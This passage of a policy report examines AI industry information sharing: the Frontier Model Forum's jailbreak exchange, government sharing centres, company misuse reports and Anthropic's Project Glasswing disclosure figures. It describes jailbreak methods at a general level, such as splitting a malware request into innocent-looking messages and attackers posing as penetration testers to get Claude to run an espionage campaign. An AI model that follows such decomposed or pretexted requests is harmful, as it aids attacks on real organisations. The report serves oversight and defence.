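
The 2015 cybersecurity law's antitrust protection may cover the Forum's members when they share a jailbreak that produces malware, but almost certainly not when they share a finding that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus.

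People disagree about how serious the antitrust problem was. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal barriers a myth, because US agencies have maintained for over two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information is lawful. That is a good answer for jailbreaks and attackers' network addresses, but it is less reassuring for information about models' capabilities, which is more relevant to competition and often has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

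### One weakness, from finder to recipient

Suppose testers at Firm A find that their model refuses to write malware when asked directly, but will produce it if the user spreads the request over a dozen innocent-looking messages about network maintenance. This is a vulnerability, so the agreement covers it. The testers write down the method, the messages they used and how often it worked. They leave out customers' conversations, the design of Firm A's filters and the release date of the model that will contain the fix, because other firms don't need these details to protect themselves. Firm A then sends the write-up to the other members through the Forum's confidential channel.

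Firm B tries the messages on its own model and finds that they work about half the time. The agreement permits this as a vulnerability assessment. Firm B's engineers then generate several thousand variations and train the model to recognise the pattern. The agreement permits this too, because it expressly allows synthetic data for closing a known safety gap.

Meanwhile, Firm B's sales staff are competing with Firm A for a contract with a bank. Showing the bank Firm A's failure would win them the contract, but that is not among the nine permitted uses. The case is harder if the engineers notice that the new training examples also make their model better at long conversations in general. Using the examples that way would break the rules, but one training run can serve both purposes, and Firm A has no obvious way to find out. The Forum has described no audit or penalty, so the agreement probably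 depends, like the Traffic Light Protocol, on members wanting to receive the next warning.

Firm B might also think a government cyber agency should know, but none of the nine uses mentions passing an item to a government. Firm B could report what it found in its own model, though it would presumably need Firm A's consent to pass on the original item.

### What the first year achieved

The Frontier Model Forum says in its brief that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications: the announcement, a progress update from February 2026 and the brief. In the update, the most detailed of the three, the Forum reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says it had also used the agreement to develop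 guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads.

None of the three publications includes the agreement's text, the number of items shared, how long recipients took to act, or an example of a weakness that one member fixed because another had warned it. The need for secrecy explains only part of this. NASA publishes the number of aviation reports and alerts each month without naming any pilot. With only six members, reporting that one dangerous capability had been disclosed might lead people to guess whose it was, but an annual total of jailbreaks would reveal very little, as would an account of an old jailbreak that every member had since fixed.

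Outsiders have few other ways to check. They could try a known jailbreak on all six companies' models and see how quickly it stopped working, but a company might have learned of it from its own testers or from the internet. Comparing members with non-members would also be inconclusive, because the two groups already differed before the agreement existed. In Wang and colleagues' study, which predates it, the Forum's six members averaged 74.4% across all the commitments and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

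Still, the exchange is probably useful, since six competitors have little reason to keep up a channel that wastes their engineers' time. But nobody outside the Forum can tell whether the exchange has prevented a few embarrassing failures or a great deal of harm. The Forum could answer much of that question with very little effort by publishing a yearly table of items shared, by category, with the number that led to a change.

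### Bringing governments in

Unlike the 2023 commitment, the 2025 agreement does not include governments. In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to add other frontier companies first and build channels with governments "as needed". By May it was exploring appropriate information sharing with government partners. At NIST's workshop that month, the Forum said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting, which keeps it out of the dispute over whether companies should have to report near misses.

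Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, argued before a House homeland security subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the hacking skills of the newest models should not have surprised anyone (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Yet few policymakers had followed the trend. Meserole wanted better channels between the companies and government, and offered three pieces of advice.

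- Officials should strengthen the channels that already exist, including the Forum's own and those between individual developers and the government's testing centre at NIST, instead of creating new institutions.
- They should make clear what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency.
- They should ask for a small amount of useful information and not a large volume of it.

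The second piece of advice is the most useful, because only government can provide that clarity. The first would benefit the Forum's own channel, but it fits poorly with the rest of the testimony. The Forum's members had been able to warn one another about dangerous capabilities for over a year, and policymakers were still poorly informed. This must be partly because the agreement did not include policymakers.

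President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had already called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with the testing centre at NIST and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, power companies and others. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The official wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel the need for a parallel group. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) adds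 that the government did not want to duplicate what companies might already have.

The centre does not appear to have opened since, and the administration has started several overlapping efforts. In early June an executive order directed agencies to bring AI developers into existing cyber information-sharing programmes, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Meserole recommended something similar two days later. The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). In July the White House promised that AI developers and essential services would use the new arrangements to share information about flaws and coordinate their responses (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and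 Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). By mid-August CISA was describing the clearinghouse as a much smaller service that sorts reports and removes duplicates before sending them to an existing platform (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

On 12 November, a White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the agency that had been preparing the AI-ISAC, was missing from public discussion of the task force. Neither the clearinghouse nor the reporting of attacks covers everything the AI-ISAC was meant to do. A company that discovers a new jailbreak, or finds that its model has become dangerously good at biology, still has no obvious single place in government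 to report it.

### The case for a fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a different sort of institution, a fusion centre, where people from several organisations combine what they know, including secret intelligence. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) starts from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 12 June the government forced the company to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak that did not defeat its safeguards in general. The government let the models return on 30 June. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went along.

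The argument for a fusion centre is that developers and intelligence agencies each hold information the other needs. A developer knows what its model can do and how its safeguards fail. Intelligence agencies know who is trying to build a weapon and which step is holding them up, but they keep that knowledge classified. Without it, a developer cannot easily tell whether its model's answer about a virus is harmless textbook material or the information a weapons programme lacks. Hersman thinks the next crisis will be biological and harder to handle than hacking. Cyberattacks are common and defenders already have ways to warn one another, whereas biological attacks are rare and government and industry have no established channel between them.

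The Forum's agreement covers biological risks, so the companies can warn one another about them, but it cannot supply information the government holds. Several research groups have reached similar conclusions, and Hersman cites proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. Gekker and colleagues consulted just over 20 experts, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security, though only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

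A jailbreak dispute like the one in June would be a fair test of any of these designs. Both sides needed to know how reliably the method worked, what it let a user do and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The Forum's members could have answered the last question quickly by trying the method on their own models, but a confidential answer from Anthropic's competitors would have done little to settle the dispute in public. Technical staff at a government centre could have repeated the tests and given officials a result independent of industry.

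### A small club, and who else might be listening

The agreement covers only six firms, which makes it easier to keep a dangerous jailbreak secret but leaves other companies without warning. An attacker whose method stops working on the members' models can try it on those companies' models instead. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu all signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but none of them belongs to the Forum. The planned pilot with other frontier companies should help. Including Chinese developers will be harder, since Meserole's testimony treats foreign rivals' copying of American models as a threat in itself, and export controls may limit what American firms can tell them.

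Membership also brings influence, because the Forum uses what its members share to write guidance on good practice and contributes to formal standards. A smaller company may one day have to follow a standard based partly on evidence it has never seen. Publishing the evidence once the underlying weakness is fixed would remove much of this problem.

Companies worry most that, if governments join, an agency might use what they share against them. American law does little to reassure them. The 2015 law remains in force only through short extensions, and its protections never covered much of what the agreement covers. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts that the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council through which it consulted industry in March 2025. The replacement council, set up 15 months later, lacks the old one's liability protections, according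 to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

The June withdrawal will have made the worry worse. A developer that finds a narrow jailbreak now knows that the government has taken two models off the market over what their developer considered a narrow jailbreak, so it may decide not to report it. But officials can hear about the jailbreak from a competitor, a researcher or a customer, and they may then act without the developer's account of how serious it is. If the government promised to test reported weaknesses before ordering any withdrawal, except in an emergency, companies would have a better reason to report them and the government would still be free to act.

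## Company reports on the misuse of their models

The largest AI developers occasionally publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports reach companies and governments outside the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange, but they also reach attackers. The developers leave out much of what an outsider would need to check the reports.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

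Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. In mid-September, the company had caught a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

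Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. To get around this, the attackers pretended to be security firms testing their clients' defences and divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Their own software assigned the tasks and tracked the results. Claude looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and approved each major step, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in.

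Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress that December (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic scans activity with classifiers, programs that flag likely hacking, and with rules that match known malicious patterns. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm, and staff started investigating immediately.

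Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it did not name. It also sent technical indicators to partners, including other frontier developers with which it had agreements to share threat intelligence. The public learned of the campaign about seven weeks after those ten days ended.

### How much of the work the model did

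Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. Two examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours working through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time spent in these examples.

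Both examples begin after the attackers had finished the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said this took the most human effort, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a discovery. Klein thought the same operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. Although it is only one company's estimate, that figure is more useful to a government than the 80 to 90% because it compares the attack with what the group could have done without the model.

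A mistake in the shorter summary that Anthropic published with the report shows how much readers had to take on trust. The summary first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". An engineer might have doubted the original figure, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to disprove it. Journalists also made mistakes. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it had targeted.

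### The missing indicators

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can use these indicators to work out whether the same campaign has hit it too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report had nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

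Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked for much more detail about how it worked, including which tasks the model had sped up, how often people had stepped in and where the model had failed. Outside confirmation was unlikely to come quickly because, as SC Media pointed out, victims may have to finish their own investigations before they speak, and governments coordinate carefully before they publicly blame anyone.

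Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. He also said he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since the prompts that deceived Claude would help other attackers, and details of a break-in might identify a victim that had not yet told its customers.

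The case for withholding the attackers' network addresses is much weaker. Anthropic had banned the accounts in September, so the group already knew it had been caught. After two months the addresses may have been of little use for blocking new attacks, but organisations could still have searched their old records for them.

Security staff at a chemical manufacturer who read the report on the day it came out would have learned that attackers were interested in their industry and could now work on many targets at once, faster than any human team. They could have set alarms for activity at that speed and practised responding to it. But they could not have searched their records for this group, so if Anthropic had not contacted them, they could not have told whether they were a victim the company had missed. Other AI developers got more from the published version, because they learned from it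 to look for harmless-looking security tests spread across many accounts.

Anthropic has since published more, including indicators for several operations in its September 2026 report. One operation was a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played most of the people users met. Anthropic published web and network addresses that it believed the operators controlled, and privately told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their app-store checks. Publishing some details and sharing others privately in the same way would probably have met much of Beaumont's objection in 2025.

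### The hearing in Congress

Thirteen days after the espionage report came out, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the joint hearing on 17 December, Graham asked for more government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and help getting AI tools to defenders. In a later written answer, Graham urged Congress to set up formal channels like those that serve power companies and other critical industries. Graham also wanted tight controls on advanced chip exports to China, a policy that would slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

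Graham could not answer some basic questions about the Department of Homeland Security. Representative Dale Strong asked what the department and CISA could see when someone misuses an AI tool for hacking, and Graham did not know. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one but offered to follow up. Graham's team tests models while Klein's handles misuse, so the department may have received the warning without Graham knowing. But the committee that oversees the department got no public answer about whether the warning had arrived.

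Members also added details that were missing from the evidence. Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack by the Chinese government on American organisations. Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, and neither it nor Anthropic's report gave the number of American targets. Much of the remaining time went on chip sales, immigration and electricity for data centres.

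Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, thought the report had shown Congress where the country was vulnerable. He proposed a working group of outside experts that would report back. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes a later briefing, in April 2026, when the two companies told the committee's staff about new models with strong hacking skills. This briefing was more timely because Anthropic was still withholding one of the models, Mythos Preview, from public release.

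### Why the figures cannot be added together

Other companies publish misuse reports, but they draw on different evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, also uses investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which sends staff to organisations after a break-in. Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report in July on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware.

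| Report | Where the evidence comes from | What it covers | Why a count would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Use of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 | Notable cases in seven areas, from hacking to biology | Leaves out ordinary misuse |
| OpenAI, October | ChatGPT accounts and the operators' public activity | One Russian and one Iranian influence operation | Leaves out hacking and fraud |
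| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May | Mandiant's cases, use of Gemini, and Google's own research | Attackers' use of AI | Mixes misuse of Google's model with attacks found elsewhere |
| Microsoft, July | Work by its threat intelligence team | One method of theft and malware delivery | Overlaps with a case in Anthropic's report |

Anthropic and Microsoft both reported on a Russian espionage group that attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic saw the group using Claude, while Microsoft described the method of attack. The account is more credible because the two companies had different evidence, but anyone adding up cases could count the operation twice. The dating apps could be counted three times, because their operators used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies and another model to make pictures.

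The companies also choose what to include. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that the company withheld the institutions and countries involved in its five biology cases. Anthropic did name the countries in its cases on conventional weapons. OpenAI spreads its material over several publications. In August it described an operation in Cambodia that ran romance and investment scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A reader who saw only the October report might think that OpenAI's main problem was propaganda.

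Even the numbers within one report can be hard to compare. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in which Alibaba covertly copied Claude's abilities between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million in which DeepSeek did so over 14 days in July. The first total is about 12 times the second, but it covers a longer period, and Alibaba's daily rate was only about twice DeepSeek's. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek.

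Accounts are no better as a unit for counting misuse. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts, while a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A count of fraudulent accounts would make Alibaba's case look enormous and miss the activist's. Victims are just as awkward to count because a single break-in can affect many of them. One group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

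In October 2025, OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI also reported millions of scam checks a month, so if both sides of the ratio count conversations, scammers were still having at least several hundred thousand a month. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, since one conversation can produce a script that a gang sends to thousands of people.

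Outsiders can check propaganda more easily than hacking because it has to appear in public. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers listed by a think tank in one such campaign said they had no real connection with it. But outsiders can't tell from public posts who is behind them. In OpenAI's October case, Russian operators set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's material themselves. A search for AI-written text would therefore have missed much of the operation.

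### One dangerous user

A public report would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had to decide whether to give one person's name to the police. When it closed the shooter's account in June 2025, its threshold for telling the police was "credible and imminent planning", and the word "imminent" may be why it did not contact them. The shooting came eight months later, so even a perfect reviewer might have found no imminent plan in June. If so, the fault lay mainly in the rule and only partly, if at all, in how staff applied it. The shooter also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI did not notice in time to reconsider.

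OpenAI says it would have referred the June account under its looser rules, which were probably in force before the shooting. It could have used them to recheck accounts it had already banned, starting with those banned for violence. Either it did not do this or the review missed the account. Any company that lowers its threshold should recheck its recent bans, which is far less intrusive than searching everyone's conversations again.

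OpenAI promised Canada's ministers direct contacts for the police, but only the provincial privacy commissioner's order, which OpenAI has contested, would let an outsider check the company's account of its own decision. This is a slightly unusual role for a privacy regulator, which normally works to keep such conversations from spreading.

Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police raises a serious privacy objection, which a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning a killing. A very good screening process catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police would then receive 45 real warnings and about 5,000 false ones. The people wrongly reported might include novelists, teenagers making a bad joke and people describing violent thoughts that frighten them. Armed officers could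 be sent to some of their homes. Other users who heard about this might stop confiding in a chatbot that would have told them to get help.

A stricter rule reduces false warnings but misses more killers. Technical findings can't settle how to weigh one against the other, so a legislature should decide. At present each company decides privately, and OpenAI changed its rule without public debate. A sensible rule would probably drop the requirement that violence be imminent but still require specific evidence of intent and have a trained person review every case. It would also let the company ask a police contact for advice before giving a name.

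### What a public body can use

Misuse reports are good evidence about methods. They can show that a new kind of attack has happened at least once, which is often enough to justify a new test or category. Google has reported that an attacker used an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes AI helped to develop the exploit. Google said this was the first such case it knew of. A standards body can start preparing for such exploits before it knows how many exist.

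The reports also offer other developers lessons about detecting misuse. In both the espionage campaign and the dating-app fraud, individual conversations looked innocent. The dating-app operators' instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and only the payments and the surrounding apps revealed the deception. An evaluator who checks a company's safeguards one conversation at a time will therefore miss some of the most serious misuse. Regulators could ask companies whether they look for patterns across accounts.

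Reported trends should be read with more caution. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the method used in the 2025 espionage campaign among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. This spread is credible because free software now reproduces much of what the original group had to build. Its extent is harder to judge, since better detection also turns up more cases.

A legislature cannot learn how common misuse is from cases that companies have selected. To measure this, companies would have to review random samples of activity, using the same definitions over the same period, and publish how often their reviewers disagreed. Full lists of operations would also help, if a neutral body could compare them confidentially. Suppose one company found 40 operations, another found 30, and ten were on both lists. If the two had searched independently and every operation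 was equally easy to find, the best estimate of the total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 10, or 120. The published reports cannot be used for this calculation because the companies pick the cases they find most interesting.

A company could usefully publish each year how many accounts its staff considered referring to the police, how many they referred and how quickly. It cannot say how many of the referrals were worthwhile unless the police tell it what they found.

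## Project Glasswing and the disclosure of software flaws found by AI

In early 2026, Anthropic used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for flaws. The model found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it, had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also wrote attacks that exploited many of the flaws, mostly without human guidance.

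A general release would have given criminals the same abilities. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that the company still lacked safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers. Anthropic also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon. It therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, so that they could fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had anything similar.

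### Who got the model

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: seven large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

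At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for confidentiality, in a statement quoted by Tech Brew. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026). Financial regulators had been pressing for such a change in private, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The new terms permit sharing but don't require it, so a bank can still choose what to tell its supervisor.

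The programme grew quickly. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In August, business customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but they could not use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October, Anthropic folded the programme into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

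### From finding to publication

A flaw that Anthropic finds in an open-source program normally goes through five steps.

1. The model scans the code and records a candidate, which may be a crash or just a suspicion.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report.
3. The program's maintainers receive the report privately, with a suggested repair where one exists.
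4. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install it.
5. Anthropic publishes the details.

The usual deadline for the last step is 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If a maintainer receives a report on 1 March and no patch appears, Anthropic may publish on 30 May. If the maintainer releases a patch on 15 March, the full technical details should follow around 29 April. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers can study the flaw.

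Other organizations that find flaws follow different timelines. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 90 days for a patch and another 30 before publication, while OpenAI sets no deadline by default, a choice it calls "developer-friendly". For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten the company's deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days.

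Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon have similar models and can find the same flaws. But they help only if someone has time to write the patch, and in 2026 often no one did.

### Following the numbers

In May, Anthropic published its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), along with a public dashboard. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can't follow most of this work, because the dashboard covers only what Anthropic itself found in open-source software.

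The public learns of a flaw long after Anthropic does. A firm can take weeks to check the flaw, a patch can take up to 90 more days, and the details can take another 45 to appear. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patch to find out. Readers may also misunderstand the word "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* means that Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainers, not that it has made the flaw public.

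The table tracks the open-source findings through the year. The last column comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report.

| 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Repaired (dashboard) | Repaired as a share of reports | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,298 | 421 | 18.3% | 202 |
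| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 217 |

The September row relies on *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security company VulnCheck. The number of reports in that row is the sum of 2,096 ledger entries awaiting a repair and 202 marked fixed. The November row gives the latest count from Anthropic (2026). Repairs rose from 0.4% of all candidates in May to 1.6% in September and 1.7% in November.

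The share of reports that led to a repair fell in the autumn, even though repairs rose by about half, because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports in the same two months. Maintainers had hardly had time to deal with the new ones. It is fairer to compare the repairs with older reports. If all 421 repairs in the September count were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, then about 26% of those reports had led to a repair after more than 90 days. The true share is probably lower, since some of the repairs must have been for flaws reported later.

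In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs: most reports were still within the 90 days, the company had not noticed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. By September, the first reason no longer applied to the May reports. Unnoticed patches may explain some of the remaining gap between reports and repairs, but overload is probably the main cause.

The reports also cover only a small part of what Anthropic knows. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they had checked had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or repeated another finding. Many were real flaws that Anthropic had not reported because it lacked the staff, and anyone who stole that list would know about them before the people who could repair them. Another problem with delay is that maintainers may patch a flaw before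 Anthropic tells them about it. Garrity found 18 such cases in September.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic could not publish thousands of unrepaired flaws to support its April claims, so it used a cryptographic commitment. This method lets a company commit publicly to the exact text of a secret document and reveal it later. The company runs the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint.

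A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the secret is GATE OPEN. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each by its position in the phrase, and add the results:

7×1 + 1×2 + 20×3 + 5×4 + 15×5 + 16×6 + 5×7 + 14×8 = 407

The company publishes 407. After someone has locked the gate, the company reveals the phrase, and anyone can repeat the sum. If the company had changed the phrase to GATE SHUT, the sum would have been 539, and anyone could have detected the change.

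The toy example is easy to cheat because many other phrases add up to 407. Anthropic uses a standard function called SHA-3-512, whose fingerprints are 128 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to the document. An outsider could still find a short secret by testing guesses, but Anthropic's documents are hard to guess because they include a technical description, steps for reproducing the flaw and a separate fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it.

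Anthropic published its first fingerprints with the April announcement and has kept the ledger since 22 May. A new entry shows a fingerprint and a date. The severity ratings appear after Anthropic has sent the report, and the name of the program appears when the disclosure period ends. A reader can then download the original document, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives the exact format, and in it the company promises never to remove a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding.

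A matching fingerprint proves that Anthropic had that exact document when the fingerprint appeared. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that the maintainer has received the report. It also does not prove the date beside it, which comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the fingerprint. An outsider who wants firm evidence of the date needs a saved copy of the page.

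The ledger is also far from complete. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, so about 30,600 candidates had no public fingerprint. The partners' private findings had none either. The method could still help governments. If an agency doubted a sealed entry, Anthropic could show the agency the document in confidence, and the agency could check that the company had not written it after the question came up.

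### What the critics got right

Bruce Schneier, a well-known American security expert, was one of the first to question the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also wrote that almost nobody had patched the flaws, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that the company was asking people to trust it without providing details.

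Schneier's complaint about trust was fair for the partners' 10,000 findings, which outsiders could not check at all. It was less fair for the open-source findings, since the ledger had been public for two weeks and withholding the details of an unrepaired flaw is normal practice. Schneier also denied, without offering evidence, that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Some evidence suggested it was. Mozilla's 271 fixes were more than ten times what it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with an older Anthropic model, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic chose which results to quote, so they don't show how large the advantage was.

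VulnCheck's criticism is more detailed. Garrity began tracking Anthropic's findings in April, and in June wrote *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which called the ledger "a meaningful first step" but also found that ten flaws remained secret after the 90-day deadline. VulnCheck's tone was harsher by November, when *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked fixed, only 15 more than in September, against 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

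The figure of 15 is misleading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the dashboard listed 629 repairs, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Maintainers repaired another 208 flaws in the two months, according to the dashboard. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September. Anthropic is partly to blame, because it published two different counts of repairs and could have expected critics to use the lower one.

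VulnCheck also questioned how Anthropic could say that 94.2% of its findings were genuine when it had marked so many as duplicates. Anthropic defines the figure as the share of findings that the outside firms confirmed as real bugs, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. The firms had checked 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total. Anthropic sends them the findings that look serious first, so readers can infer very little about the other 83% from this figure.

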